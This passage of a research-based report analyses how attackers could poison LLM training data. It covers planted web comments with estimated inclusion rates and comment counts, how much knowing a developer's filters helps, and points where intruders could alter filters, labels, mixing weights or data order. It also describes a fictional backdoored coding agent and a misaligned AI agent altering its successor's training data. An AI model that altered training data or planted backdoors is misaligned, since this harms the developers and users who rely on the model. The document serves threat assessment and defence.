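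The evidence for Wikipedia is older. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the researchers published it. The 2024 version of their paper still says that articles are copied in a fixed order. It proposes randomizing the order or adding a delay to allow for corrections, but doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either. If the order is still fixed, an attacker can still predict most of what they need to. Either way, later edits can't repair snapshots that Wikimedia has already released.

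### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by using automated software to post comments on blogs, news sites and other pages, where crawlers could collect them. Spammers and propagandists already post comments this way to influence human readers.

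The researchers call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates inclusion probability by measuring each of the three terms in the formula given earlier.

For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extractor used for Dolma 3. The extractor kept the planted text 71.9% of the time.

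The third term combines several of Dolma 3's filters. General rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% overall. Removing duplicates made no difference. The full calculation is:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 have comment sections, 2,440 of those still contain the planted text after extraction, and 134 reach the training set.

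An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to go through about 190,000 pages, but software can skip most of them because they have no comment section. A comment that appears on a page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of inclusion, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments, and 500,000 documents would take more than 12 million.

Even these totals may be too low. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the gibberish and command experiments, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough if each contained only a short comment.

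The filters score whole pages, so a comment's wording has little effect on whether it gets through. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had passed, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. Whether a comment was true made no difference to the filters either, and one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed all of them.

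### How reliable is the 0.13% estimate?

The first term is probably too high, because many of the pages it counts have comment sections that don't accept comments from strangers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had forms that anyone could use without an account. An attacker limited to those forms would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% per crawled page and would need to try about 820,000 pages to place 250 documents. Creating accounts would open up more pages but would take more work and give site owners another chance to block the attacker.

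Moderators and spam filters reduce the chance further, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether a site uses them. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on sites they had set up themselves with WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the comment pages they found. Their anonymous comments appeared in the extracted text. The test shows that the route works technically on a site with default settings, but not how often a real site would publish the comment and leave it up until a crawler arrives.

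A comment can't enter a Common Crawl snapshot that already exists, so a short campaign would affect only the newest part of a collection like Olmo 3's. Comments that stay online for years could appear in many snapshots.

Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and results can vary widely between pipelines. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent but deliberately wrong text and code. Among pipelines for public web datasets, its text survived 50.8% of the time in a reproduction of C4's, 13.0% in FineWeb's and 0.1% in DCLM's. DCLM's pipeline kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages, so its low rate came from rejecting nearly all text, not from detecting the errors. Private developers use their own filters, and their inclusion rates could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

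The same study came closest to a live test by looking at tools like Poison Fountain, which some opponents of AI already run on public websites. The researchers identified eight such sites from posts on Reddit and searched Common Crawl for their output. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three of them, all run by the tools' own developers. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. Of the other five sites, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text in the visitor's browser so that the saved page was empty, one returned only error messages, one served ordinary blog posts, and one did not appear in the archive. Owning a website evidently doesn't guarantee that a crawler will collect what is on it. These operators also had complete control of their pages, so the results don't show how many comments would get past a moderator.

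Program code seems to face much weaker filtering. In a reproduction of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Reviewers had found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code. But the pipeline collects files from repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there, which the researchers did not do.

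### Why advertisements fail and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work as a way to plant text, although it looks even easier because an advertiser can pay a network to place text on thousands of sites without the site owners approving each advert. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, and 92.9% were empty placeholders. Nearly all the rest were of a kind they could not classify, and a few were image banners. None contained a text advert.

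A web page supplies only an advertising slot and a short program that requests an advert when somebody opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so it doesn't collect the advert. Some other crawlers do run it, so the researchers fetched 10,000 pages again with a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of the adverts sat in separate frames that browsers keep isolated from the page's own text. Another 5.6% of slots contained text in the page itself, all of it either automatic suggestions from Google or stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which do appear as ordinary text. Publishers normally approve these one by one, so they are hard to place in large numbers.

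A comment that gets through the filters may still be rewritten, because some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The planted content came from the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had used.

| Planted content | Part that had to survive | Survival rate |
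|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of instructions after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the odd strings that the three backdoors rely on, but most of the ordinary claims survived because the rewriting model preserved the page's meaning. For a false or biased claim, rewriting would lower the inclusion probability from 0.13% to about 0.09%. Hu and colleagues stated their rules in plain prose, with a company's name in a file path as the trigger, so those rules might survive as the claims did, but nobody has tested this.

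### Do planted comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues planted the company preferences mentioned earlier to measure the effect of comments that do get through. They added the poison directly to the training data. For each of three company pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 questions and answers, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. Each test used two completions that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and the researchers recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability.

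Models trained on clean data preferred the attacker's company 52% to 55% of the time, close to an even split. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate before and after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training when a model learns from example answers.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before | 0.01%, before | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.01%, after | 0.1%, after |
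|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the results fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage gave them more poisoned tokens. At 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the largest trained on about 520,000 and its preference shifted by 11.2 points. All fifteen results follow much the same curve when arranged by the number of poisoned tokens. The shift rises from 3 points at 26,000 tokens to around 20 at several million,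 then levels off. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and model size changed along with the amount of data. Still, it suggests that Souly and colleagues' finding about backdoors may extend to a simple preference with no trigger.

Instruction tuning on clean chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the 1.3B model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points, or 2.6 with a hundred times as much poison. Shifts this small could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each company pair.

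The effect also depended on the poison's format. The table's results come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in a comment section and is easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried a plain question-and-answer format and a version with no labels. At a poison rate of 0.1%, every format shifted the untuned models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the version without labels had the largest effect of the three in the 65M model, at 9.0 points, but none in the 1.3B model, where the result was slightly below the clean model's. The question-and-answer version still shifted the 1.3B model by 2.2 points.

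Even the lowest dose, 520,000 poisoned tokens in the 1.3B model's data, equals about 10,000 comments of average length. If each published comment has a 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to get roughly 260,000 of them onto real websites. Instruction tuning then mostly erased the preference that the poisoned data had taught the model.

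## What does an attacker gain by knowing a developer's sources and filters?

An attacker who knows which pages pass a developer's filters could get 250 poisoned comments into a training set by posting about 350. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to post about 6,300. Knowing the developer's sources also helps, but much of that information is already public.

### Learning the sources without a break-in

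Developers of open datasets publish nearly everything an attacker would want to know. The Olmo 3, DCLM and FineWeb teams name their data sources and share their processing tools so that others can reproduce and check the work. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same tools to refine planted text, though they leave open how much this would help.

Other developers reveal less, but their crawlers are visible. A crawler usually gives its name to each website it visits, so the site's owner can see in the server's logs which pages it fetched and when. Anthropic names its crawler, ClaudeBot, in a public notice about model training. It says the crawler doesn't access password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHA tests, and that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners can ask crawlers to keep away. An attacker can infer from this which pages ClaudeBot won't collect. A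 visit doesn't prove that a page entered a training set, since most crawled pages never do. For sources that publish regular snapshots, such as Wikipedia, an attacker can also learn from the schedule when the content will be captured.

Suppliers sometimes leave their working documents publicly accessible. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling company Surge AI, that listed websites for gig workers to use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. The spreadsheet was in a public Google Drive folder until the news site Business Insider raised the matter. A list like this could be more useful to an attacker than a list of crawled sites, because post-training datasets are much smaller and the workers consult the approved sites on purpose. The attacker would still need to change a page on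 one of those sites, and a worker would have to use that page without noticing anything wrong.

### What developers have to publish

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data in public. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, and covers data from every stage of training. California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems offered to the public in the state. The table compares the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) with the Californian requirements, as set out by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

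| Information | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers | Names, purposes and general behaviour | Not a listed topic |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped | Sources or owners of datasets, in summary |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Private datasets from suppliers | Names only if already publicly known | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
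| Dates | Collection period and latest date | Collection period, and whether collection continues |
| Filters | General measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Amounts | One of three broad size ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |

Neither law requires a developer to publish the rules or scores it uses to choose which pages to keep. The EU template doesn't require the exact mixture either, and its top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". An attacker therefore can't work out what share of the data a planted batch would make up. That may not matter much for simple backdoors, which seem to depend on the number of poisoned documents.

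Developers have published less than the EU template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers checking in early August found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 models lacked one. OpenAI, for instance, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. No provider listed the websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't specify the version, so outsiders couldn't tell which pages a model might have learned from.

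The summaries may become more detailed now that the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, came out after the August check. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

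AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the first filings describe sources in broad terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups its sources into public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March, and an appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force.

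An attacker would learn little from most of these filings that they couldn't have guessed. A complete EU summary would be more useful, because it would name the websites that supply the most text, and an attacker could then look for one with weak moderation.

### How much work does the knowledge save?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of Graf and colleagues. It applies their estimates for comments to three imaginary attackers who each want 250 poisoned documents in the training set. Those estimates were 3.4% for a page having a comment section, 71.9% for text extraction and 5.5% for the filters. The number of attempts is 250 divided by the product of whichever chances the attacker still faces:

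| What the attacker knows | Calculation | Pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the comment pages nor the filters | 250 / (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) | about 186,000 | about 6,300 |
| Which crawled pages accept comments | 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) | about 6,300 | about 6,300 |
| Also which of those pages pass the filters | 250 / 0.719 | about 350 | about 350 |

Knowing which pages have comment sections produces the largest drop in the number of pages an attacker tries, but it doesn't reduce the number of comments. It isn't much of a secret either, since anyone can see whether a page has a comment section.

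Knowing the developer's filters cuts the number of comments an attacker must post by a factor of 18, which gives moderators and spam filters far fewer chances to notice the campaign. The attacker still has to find the 350 pages, which would mean testing roughly 186,000 pages from a crawl like the one Graf and colleagues sampled. But they can do this on a downloaded copy of the crawl, where no site owner will see it. They could also run the text extractor on each page and drop those where it discards comments, which would bring the number of comments needed close to 250.

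All three totals depend on assumptions that could fail:

- **The site publishes the comment and keeps it up until the crawler arrives.** If sites did this for only one comment in ten, every figure would be ten times higher, and even the best-informed attacker would need about 3,500 comments.
- **The comment section is open to strangers.** Many aren't, which raises the uninformed attacker's total, whereas the other two can skip pages that require an account.
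- **A page that passed the filters once will pass again.** The crawler also has to return to it. In the experiment, pages passed somewhat less often with planted comments than with their original ones. If that difference is real, about a quarter of the chosen pages would stop passing and the total of 350 would rise to about 455, unless the attacker tested each page with the new comment already in place.
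- **Extraction works equally well on the chosen pages.** The figure of 71.9% is an average over all the comment pages in the experiment, and pages that pass the filters might differ.
- **The attacker has tested the filters that the developer really uses.** This is reasonable for Olmo 3, whose filters are public, but doubtful for a company that keeps its own private.

The last assumption matters most for closed models. An attacker could use public filters as a stand-in, but pipelines differ greatly, as the tests of Poison Fountain's text showed. If the developer's filters were much stricter than the public ones, even 6,300 comments might not be enough.

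### Steering what a developer collects

An attacker who knows a developer's sources can choose where to plant text, and knowing the mixture lets them estimate how often that text will appear in training. If a developer used its best-scoring pages seven times each, as in the illustrative curve in *Olmo 3*, 36 planted pages among them would appear about 250 times. It is unclear whether a model learns as much from seven copies of one page as from seven different pages.

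An attacker can also pick a subject about which little has been written. If an attacker plants 250 documents on a topic that has 1,000 ordinary ones, a fifth of the training documents on that topic come from the attacker, compared with 0.025% if there are a million ordinary ones. This share should matter more for false claims and preferences than for backdoors with rare triggers, which have little ordinary text to compete with anyway.

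Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could also more easily saturate the text available in languages with little online material, which would put developers of non-English models at particular risk. They didn't test this, but it fits the earlier finding that many smaller Wikipedia editions are easier to poison than the English one. Poisoned pages in those languages would have little effect on a model like Olmo 3, whose filters remove pages that aren't in English.

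The attacker can also try to write in a form that a quality filter scores highly, such as the question-and-answer style in the case of Olmo 3's classifier. The cut-off in that pipeline varies by topic, so a score that passes for one topic can fail for another. Because the filters score whole pages, an attacker who comments on other people's sites gains more from choosing a page likely to pass than from polishing the comment's wording.

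Form should matter more to an attacker who controls a whole document, such as a page on their own website or a file in a public code repository. Banerjee and Aarne imagine such an attack in a scenario set in 2028. Intruders learn an AI company's filters through a break-in, then flood public code repositories with material that passes them. The company's next coding agent learns to write exploitable bugs in software that looks American. The intruders would need only read access to do this. The reproduced StarCoder2 pipeline kept nearly all of Poison Fountain's code, which suggests that some code filters would block little of an attacker's code even if the attacker knew nothing about them.

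### Disclosure or secrecy?

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders have good reasons to know what went into a model. Rights holders can't enforce their rights over material they don't know a developer used, and researchers can't judge a model's likely biases without some idea of its sources. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the new laws partly to academics who called for "nutrition facts for AI". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and stresses that developers don't have to hand over datasets, proprietary algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in another brief in the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large technology companies control what the public can learn about these systems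 and that transparency laws can weaken that control.

Disclosure can also improve security. Carlini and colleagues could find the expired addresses in image datasets and alert the maintainers only because the lists were public. Graf and colleagues could test Dolma 3 because its developers had released the filters. Closed pipelines may have the same weaknesses, but outsiders can't find them or press for repairs.

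In the complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. xAI is worried about competitors, but its reasoning applies equally to poisoning. An attacker may need even less information than a rival, since it could be enough to know of one weakly moderated site that the developer favours.

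If the filters are secret, attackers also can't test a document before planting it, and may have to wait months for a new model to find out whether anything got through. A developer can't take back a disclosure, and although it can change its filters, it can't easily replace sources such as Wikipedia or Common Crawl.

Most of the benefit of disclosure comes from naming sources, but it is knowledge of the filters that reduces the number of comments an attacker needs from 6,300 to 350. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her website doesn't need its quality scores. An auditor measuring exposure to poisoning does need them, but could examine them in confidence. There is therefore a good case for publishing sources in more detail than developers do now and keeping the exact filters private, at least for companies that haven't already released them.

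Timing limits the harm from publishing sources. The EU summary is due when a model goes on the market, after its main training is over. An attacker can therefore use the list only against later training, but this is still a real advantage if the developer keeps collecting from the same sites.

Keeping filters secret is a weak defence on its own, because employees and suppliers handle parts of the pipeline and any of them can leak the details. Surge AI's spreadsheet became public through a carelessly shared folder, and the 2026 breach at Mercor showed that intruders can also steal clients' information from a supplier. After a leak, an attacker could move from the second row of the table to the third without the developer noticing. A developer would be safer choosing filters that still work when an attacker knows them, and treating secrecy as a way to slow attackers down.

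The European Commission recommends a partial compromise for websites that don't appear in a provider's summary. The provider would voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether it had used protected content from a particular domain. Rights holders could then get an answer without the provider publishing its full list. But the provider would have to check who was asking, because an attacker who had just bought an expired domain could send the same request.

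## How can a break-in be used to alter training data?

An intruder who can change files on a developer's systems can edit training data after it has been filtered, and so avoids most of the uncertainty an outsider faces. An intruder who can only read files can study the filters, then plant text on the public web that is written to pass them. Two Chinese companies have lost AI work to insiders, one through mass deletion and the other, it alleges, through code tampering. Neither case involved poisoned data.

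### From a stolen password to a trained model

An attacker can start by stealing credentials. An employee might type a password into a fake login page, or an engineer might install a tampered software package that copies the access keys on their computer. Early steps like these have already happened, as intruders got into AI developers and suppliers in 2026.

The intruder then uses the password or keys to enter internal accounts, some of which belong to people and others to programs. A filtering program that runs unattended for days needs permission to read the raw data and save the results, and anyone who steals its key gets the same permission.

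An intruder may need more time to find the right data than to break in. A developer keeps raw crawls, test samples, half-finished mixtures and data left over from old experiments, and most of these files will never be used to train a released model. The intruder has to find out which version the next training run will use.

An intruder has to alter the data before the model trains on it, and the timing also affects whether anyone can detect the change. A developer can save a fixed copy of the data, as Reflection did. Comparing the data with that copy will reveal changes made after it was saved, but not earlier ones, because the copy already contains them.

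NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, tells organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment they take it in. It recommends signing the original data cryptographically and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. But a signature shows only whose key was used to approve a change, so an intruder who has also stolen an engineer's key can make changes that appear to be the engineer's.

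Once a model has trained on the altered data, restoring the original file does not change the model. To undo the damage, the developer has to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on that data, or train again from the start.

The attack can fail at any of these steps. The stolen account may have read-only access, the developer may drop the altered dataset, or a later filter may remove the poisoned data. Even if the model learns the planted behaviour, post-training may weaken it.

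### Where an intruder can make changes

An intruder doesn't have to edit the training text itself. Changing the settings and programs that select the text can have a similar effect.

| Point of alteration | What the attacker gains | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | The developer collects a site or dataset that the attacker controls | Engineers who review the list, or anyone who traces a document to its source |
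| Crawler settings | The crawler visits chosen pages, returns more often or ignores a block | Crawl operators, and site owners who read their server logs |
| Stored files | Exact control over the wording, with no filter to pass if filtering is over | Anyone who compares the files with an earlier copy or its hashes |
| Filter code | Poison planted outside gets through, or useful text disappears | Code reviewers, and staff who track how much each filter removes |
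| Labels | Training rewards answers that people or checking programs had rejected | Annotators or suppliers who kept their own copy, and staff who recheck samples |
| Mixing weights | Poison already in the collection appears more often in training | Researchers who compare the planned mixture with the actual one |

Access to source lists and crawler settings is the weakest of these positions for an attacker. It lets the attacker change only what enters the pipeline, so the planted text still has to get through extraction and filtering. The changes also leave evidence outside the developer's control, because website owners can see the crawler's visits.

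An attacker who can edit stored files has much more control. The 250 documents behind the gibberish backdoor would be such a small part of a large training set that someone reading samples would almost certainly miss them. A hash comparison would reveal even a single changed character, but only if the developer computed the original hash before the break-in.

Filter code offers a less direct route, which Banerjee and Aarne divide into two attacks. In an "algorithm swap" the intruder replaces a working filter with a less accurate one. In an "algorithm degradation" attack the intruder interferes with the filter's development, for instance by poisoning the data that trains it. They illustrate the stakes with a calculation about how much poison an attacker has to supply. In documents, it comes to:

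documents needed before the filter = documents wanted after it / (1 − share of poison the filter catches)

To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker has to supply 250,000. Tampering with the filter so that it catches only 99% reduces that to 25,000. The tampering would hardly change the total amount of text the filter removes, because so little of that text is poison. A developer could still detect it by regularly testing the filter on known poison. Out of 1,000 such samples, about one would get through before the tampering and about ten afterwards.

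An intruder gains more by weakening a filter if that filter would have blocked the poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used specially constructed text to teach models a secret response, so that a dataset's owners could tell whether someone had trained on it. A standard quality classifier rated all of that text as low quality, so an attacker with similar material would gain a lot by disabling the classifier. But *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that choosing fine-tuning data by quality reliably removed only openly harmful examples. Malicious examples that looked harmless often stayed in, so an attacker using those would have less reason to weaken the filter.

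Labels are a promising target because post-training datasets are small. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to need inside access to change it. However, they note that if a developer trains on user feedback, an outsider could coax its chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs up.

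A small change in a dataset's mixing weight can have a large effect on what a model learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. A model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after long training, until their share of the mix passed a threshold, above which the number memorised rose quickly. Larger models had a lower threshold. An intruder who raised the weight of a planted collection might therefore give it a strong effect where it previously had none, and could make a dataset that the developer needs ineffective by lowering its weight. However, the biographies contained many separate facts, so the threshold is probably more relevant to planting a body of false claims than to planting a simple backdoor.

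An attacker could also target the order of the data. Training updates a model a little at a time, so the sequence of examples affects the result. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker could damage a model or plant a backdoor in it by reordering clean examples so that their combined updates imitated those of poisoned ones. The attack didn't add or change any data, so checking each document separately would miss it. A record of the final order, like the one Reflection saved, would reveal the change. The experiments predate today's large language models, and it's unclear whether the method would work on them.

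### Reading the filters or changing the data

An intruder with write access can attack at any point in the table that their account covers. Read access alone doesn't allow any of these attacks, but what the intruder learns is still valuable. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says that for predictive systems such as classifiers, knowing the data, code or parameters can make an attack stronger even if the attacker can't change them.

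In the comment campaign from the previous section, an attacker who knew the filters would need 350 comments instead of about 6,300. An intruder with write access could add the 250 documents directly, without posting any comments.

Not having to post 350 comments is a fairly small advantage of write access, and the others probably matter more. The intruder can write long documents instead of short comments, use exactly the format that teaches the behaviour best, and reach the private data used in post-training. Avoiding comments also matters more as the amount of poison grows. The strongest command backdoor took about 500,000 documents, which would mean publishing roughly 700,000 comments even with full knowledge of the filters. The same documents would fit in a file of around 400 megabytes, which is tiny next to a web-scale dataset.

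An attack that uses only read access is harder to trace. The intruder can copy the filter code without changing any file inside the company. The poison arrives later through the crawler as genuine web text, so comparing stored data with earlier copies won't reveal it. But the attack is slower and less certain to work, because the attacker has to wait for a new crawl and a new model, and the developer may have changed its filters by then.

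### A hypothetical attack in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a fictional attack that relies on read access. In the scenario, set in late 2028, AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives send targeted phishing messages to staff at a leading AI company and steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers. They use this access to work out what kinds of data the company's filters let through, then fill public code repositories with data of those kinds. The company's next coding agent trains on the poisoned code.

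The agent writes exploitable bugs only when a project looks American, for example because its comments follow US conventions or its names resemble those that federal contractors use. The bugs are subtle, such as a login check that fails in a rare case, and no more frequent than is normal for AI-written software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt the agent within weeks. Researchers at the company discover the backdoor only after nine months. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and the United States has to rewrite much of its software.

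The authors doubt that such a broad trigger would stay hidden. A backdoor that responds to all American code would activate constantly while an American company tested its own product, so someone could well find it before release. The authors suggest in a footnote that operatives worried about a "trigger-happy" backdoor would choose a different trigger. Banerjee had gone further in an earlier blog post and called the scenario unrealistic on this point.

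They suggest two alternatives. The trigger could be an obscure phrase that the operatives insert into code at organisations they have already penetrated. Or the backdoor could require two conditions at once, such as American code and the name of a particular agency, so that the developer's own tests would be unlikely to meet both. Either version would be harder to find but would affect far fewer victims, so Banerjee considers narrow backdoors less dangerous, though still useful against selected targets.

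The broad trigger is also weaker because clean data would contradict it, which hardly ever happens with a rare trigger. Public repositories are full of ordinary American code, and every sound example would teach the model the opposite of what the operatives want. They would probably need far more than 250 files to outweigh those examples.

Testing might still miss the backdoor, because the number of bugs in the scenario stays within the normal range. A tester who found a bug would have no reason to suspect sabotage. The developer would see the pattern only if it thought to compare the agent's bugs in American-looking projects with those in other projects. The company name that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger falls between the two extremes, because it would come up every day at one company and almost never in the developer's tests.

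### Two insider cases in China

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It later sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July because of a dispute over resources, according to TechNode (2024). A company insider told Yicai Global that the intern had repeatedly denied this and blamed another intern.

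The only thing ByteDance has publicly accused the intern of changing is code. According to an internal notice described by the South China Morning Post, the changes disrupted the training of a research model and wasted significant resources. The company says its commercial services and large language models were unaffected, and rejected rumours of more than $10 million in damage. An anonymous website, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, makes the broader allegation that the intern modified colleagues' shared training software and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). None of these accounts alleges that anyone altered training data.

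The second case did involve training data, but the insider destroyed it. An engineer at a technology company in Beijing wanted to free up space for private jobs and ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data over 17 hours, the Chinese outlet 长江云新闻 (2026) reported in *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据*. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months, and a higher court rejected the appeal in June 2026.

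The engineer claimed to have deleted the files by mistake. Prosecutors disproved this with chat messages from the engineer's phone, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). The same defence would be harder to disprove in a poisoning case, since wrong labels and badly set filters are often real mistakes.

Both companies noticed because work stopped or went wrong; the Beijing company's AI research stopped completely. These cases show that insiders can reach the systems involved. They give little evidence about whether a developer would notice a more careful attacker, because poison works best if training goes smoothly and the model performs normally on every test.

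### Who might attempt it?

Banerjee and Aarne assess five groups. Their ratings are judgements about motive, skill and risk, not estimates from recorded attacks.

| Group | Possible motive | Main obstacle | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military advantage, espionage, sabotage | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | Most likely to attack |
| Insiders | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign service | Criminal prosecution | Moderately likely |
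| Terrorist organisations | Spreading their cause, damaging military systems | Small budgets and limited skills | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that differ from what their developers intended | Limited ability and awareness | Probably not capable yet, but perhaps soon |
| Criminals | Money | Low profit for the effort | Not a leading threat |

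States are the first attackers to consider because they have the money and expertise for long operations and a history of sabotaging important technology. Banerjee gives two examples of such sabotage. The CIA passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran, and the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet is more like data poisoning because it relied on victims trusting altered equipment. Two examples are limited evidence, but the most successful sabotage may never become public.

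Insider and state threats overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee instead of breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A chief executive might secretly make a very powerful model loyal to them personally. Junior engineers attract less attention and work with the data every day. The two Chinese cases involved an intern and an engineer, and the alleged motives were a dispute over resources and a wish for extra income. Such minor motives can be enough for sabotage, but a lasting backdoor takes more planning and offers an angry employee less immediate satisfaction.

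An AI agent that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, might alter its successor's training data to pass those goals on. It could have legitimate access to that data, since developers already use AI to write code and increasingly to do research. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time probably lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness to do this. This rating is the most likely to go out of date because AI systems are improving quickly.

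Terrorist organisations would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data, which needs no break-in. Better AI hacking tools could change that by giving less skilled groups methods that once required a state's resources.

Criminals rank last because ransomware and data theft pay better. Banerjee and Aarne considered one way to profit, in which an attacker makes a model favour certain shares, buys them, and waits for investors to follow the model's advice. But the attacker couldn't predict how much traders would rely on the model or when the developer would release it, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

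### Wouldn't an intruder rather steal the model?

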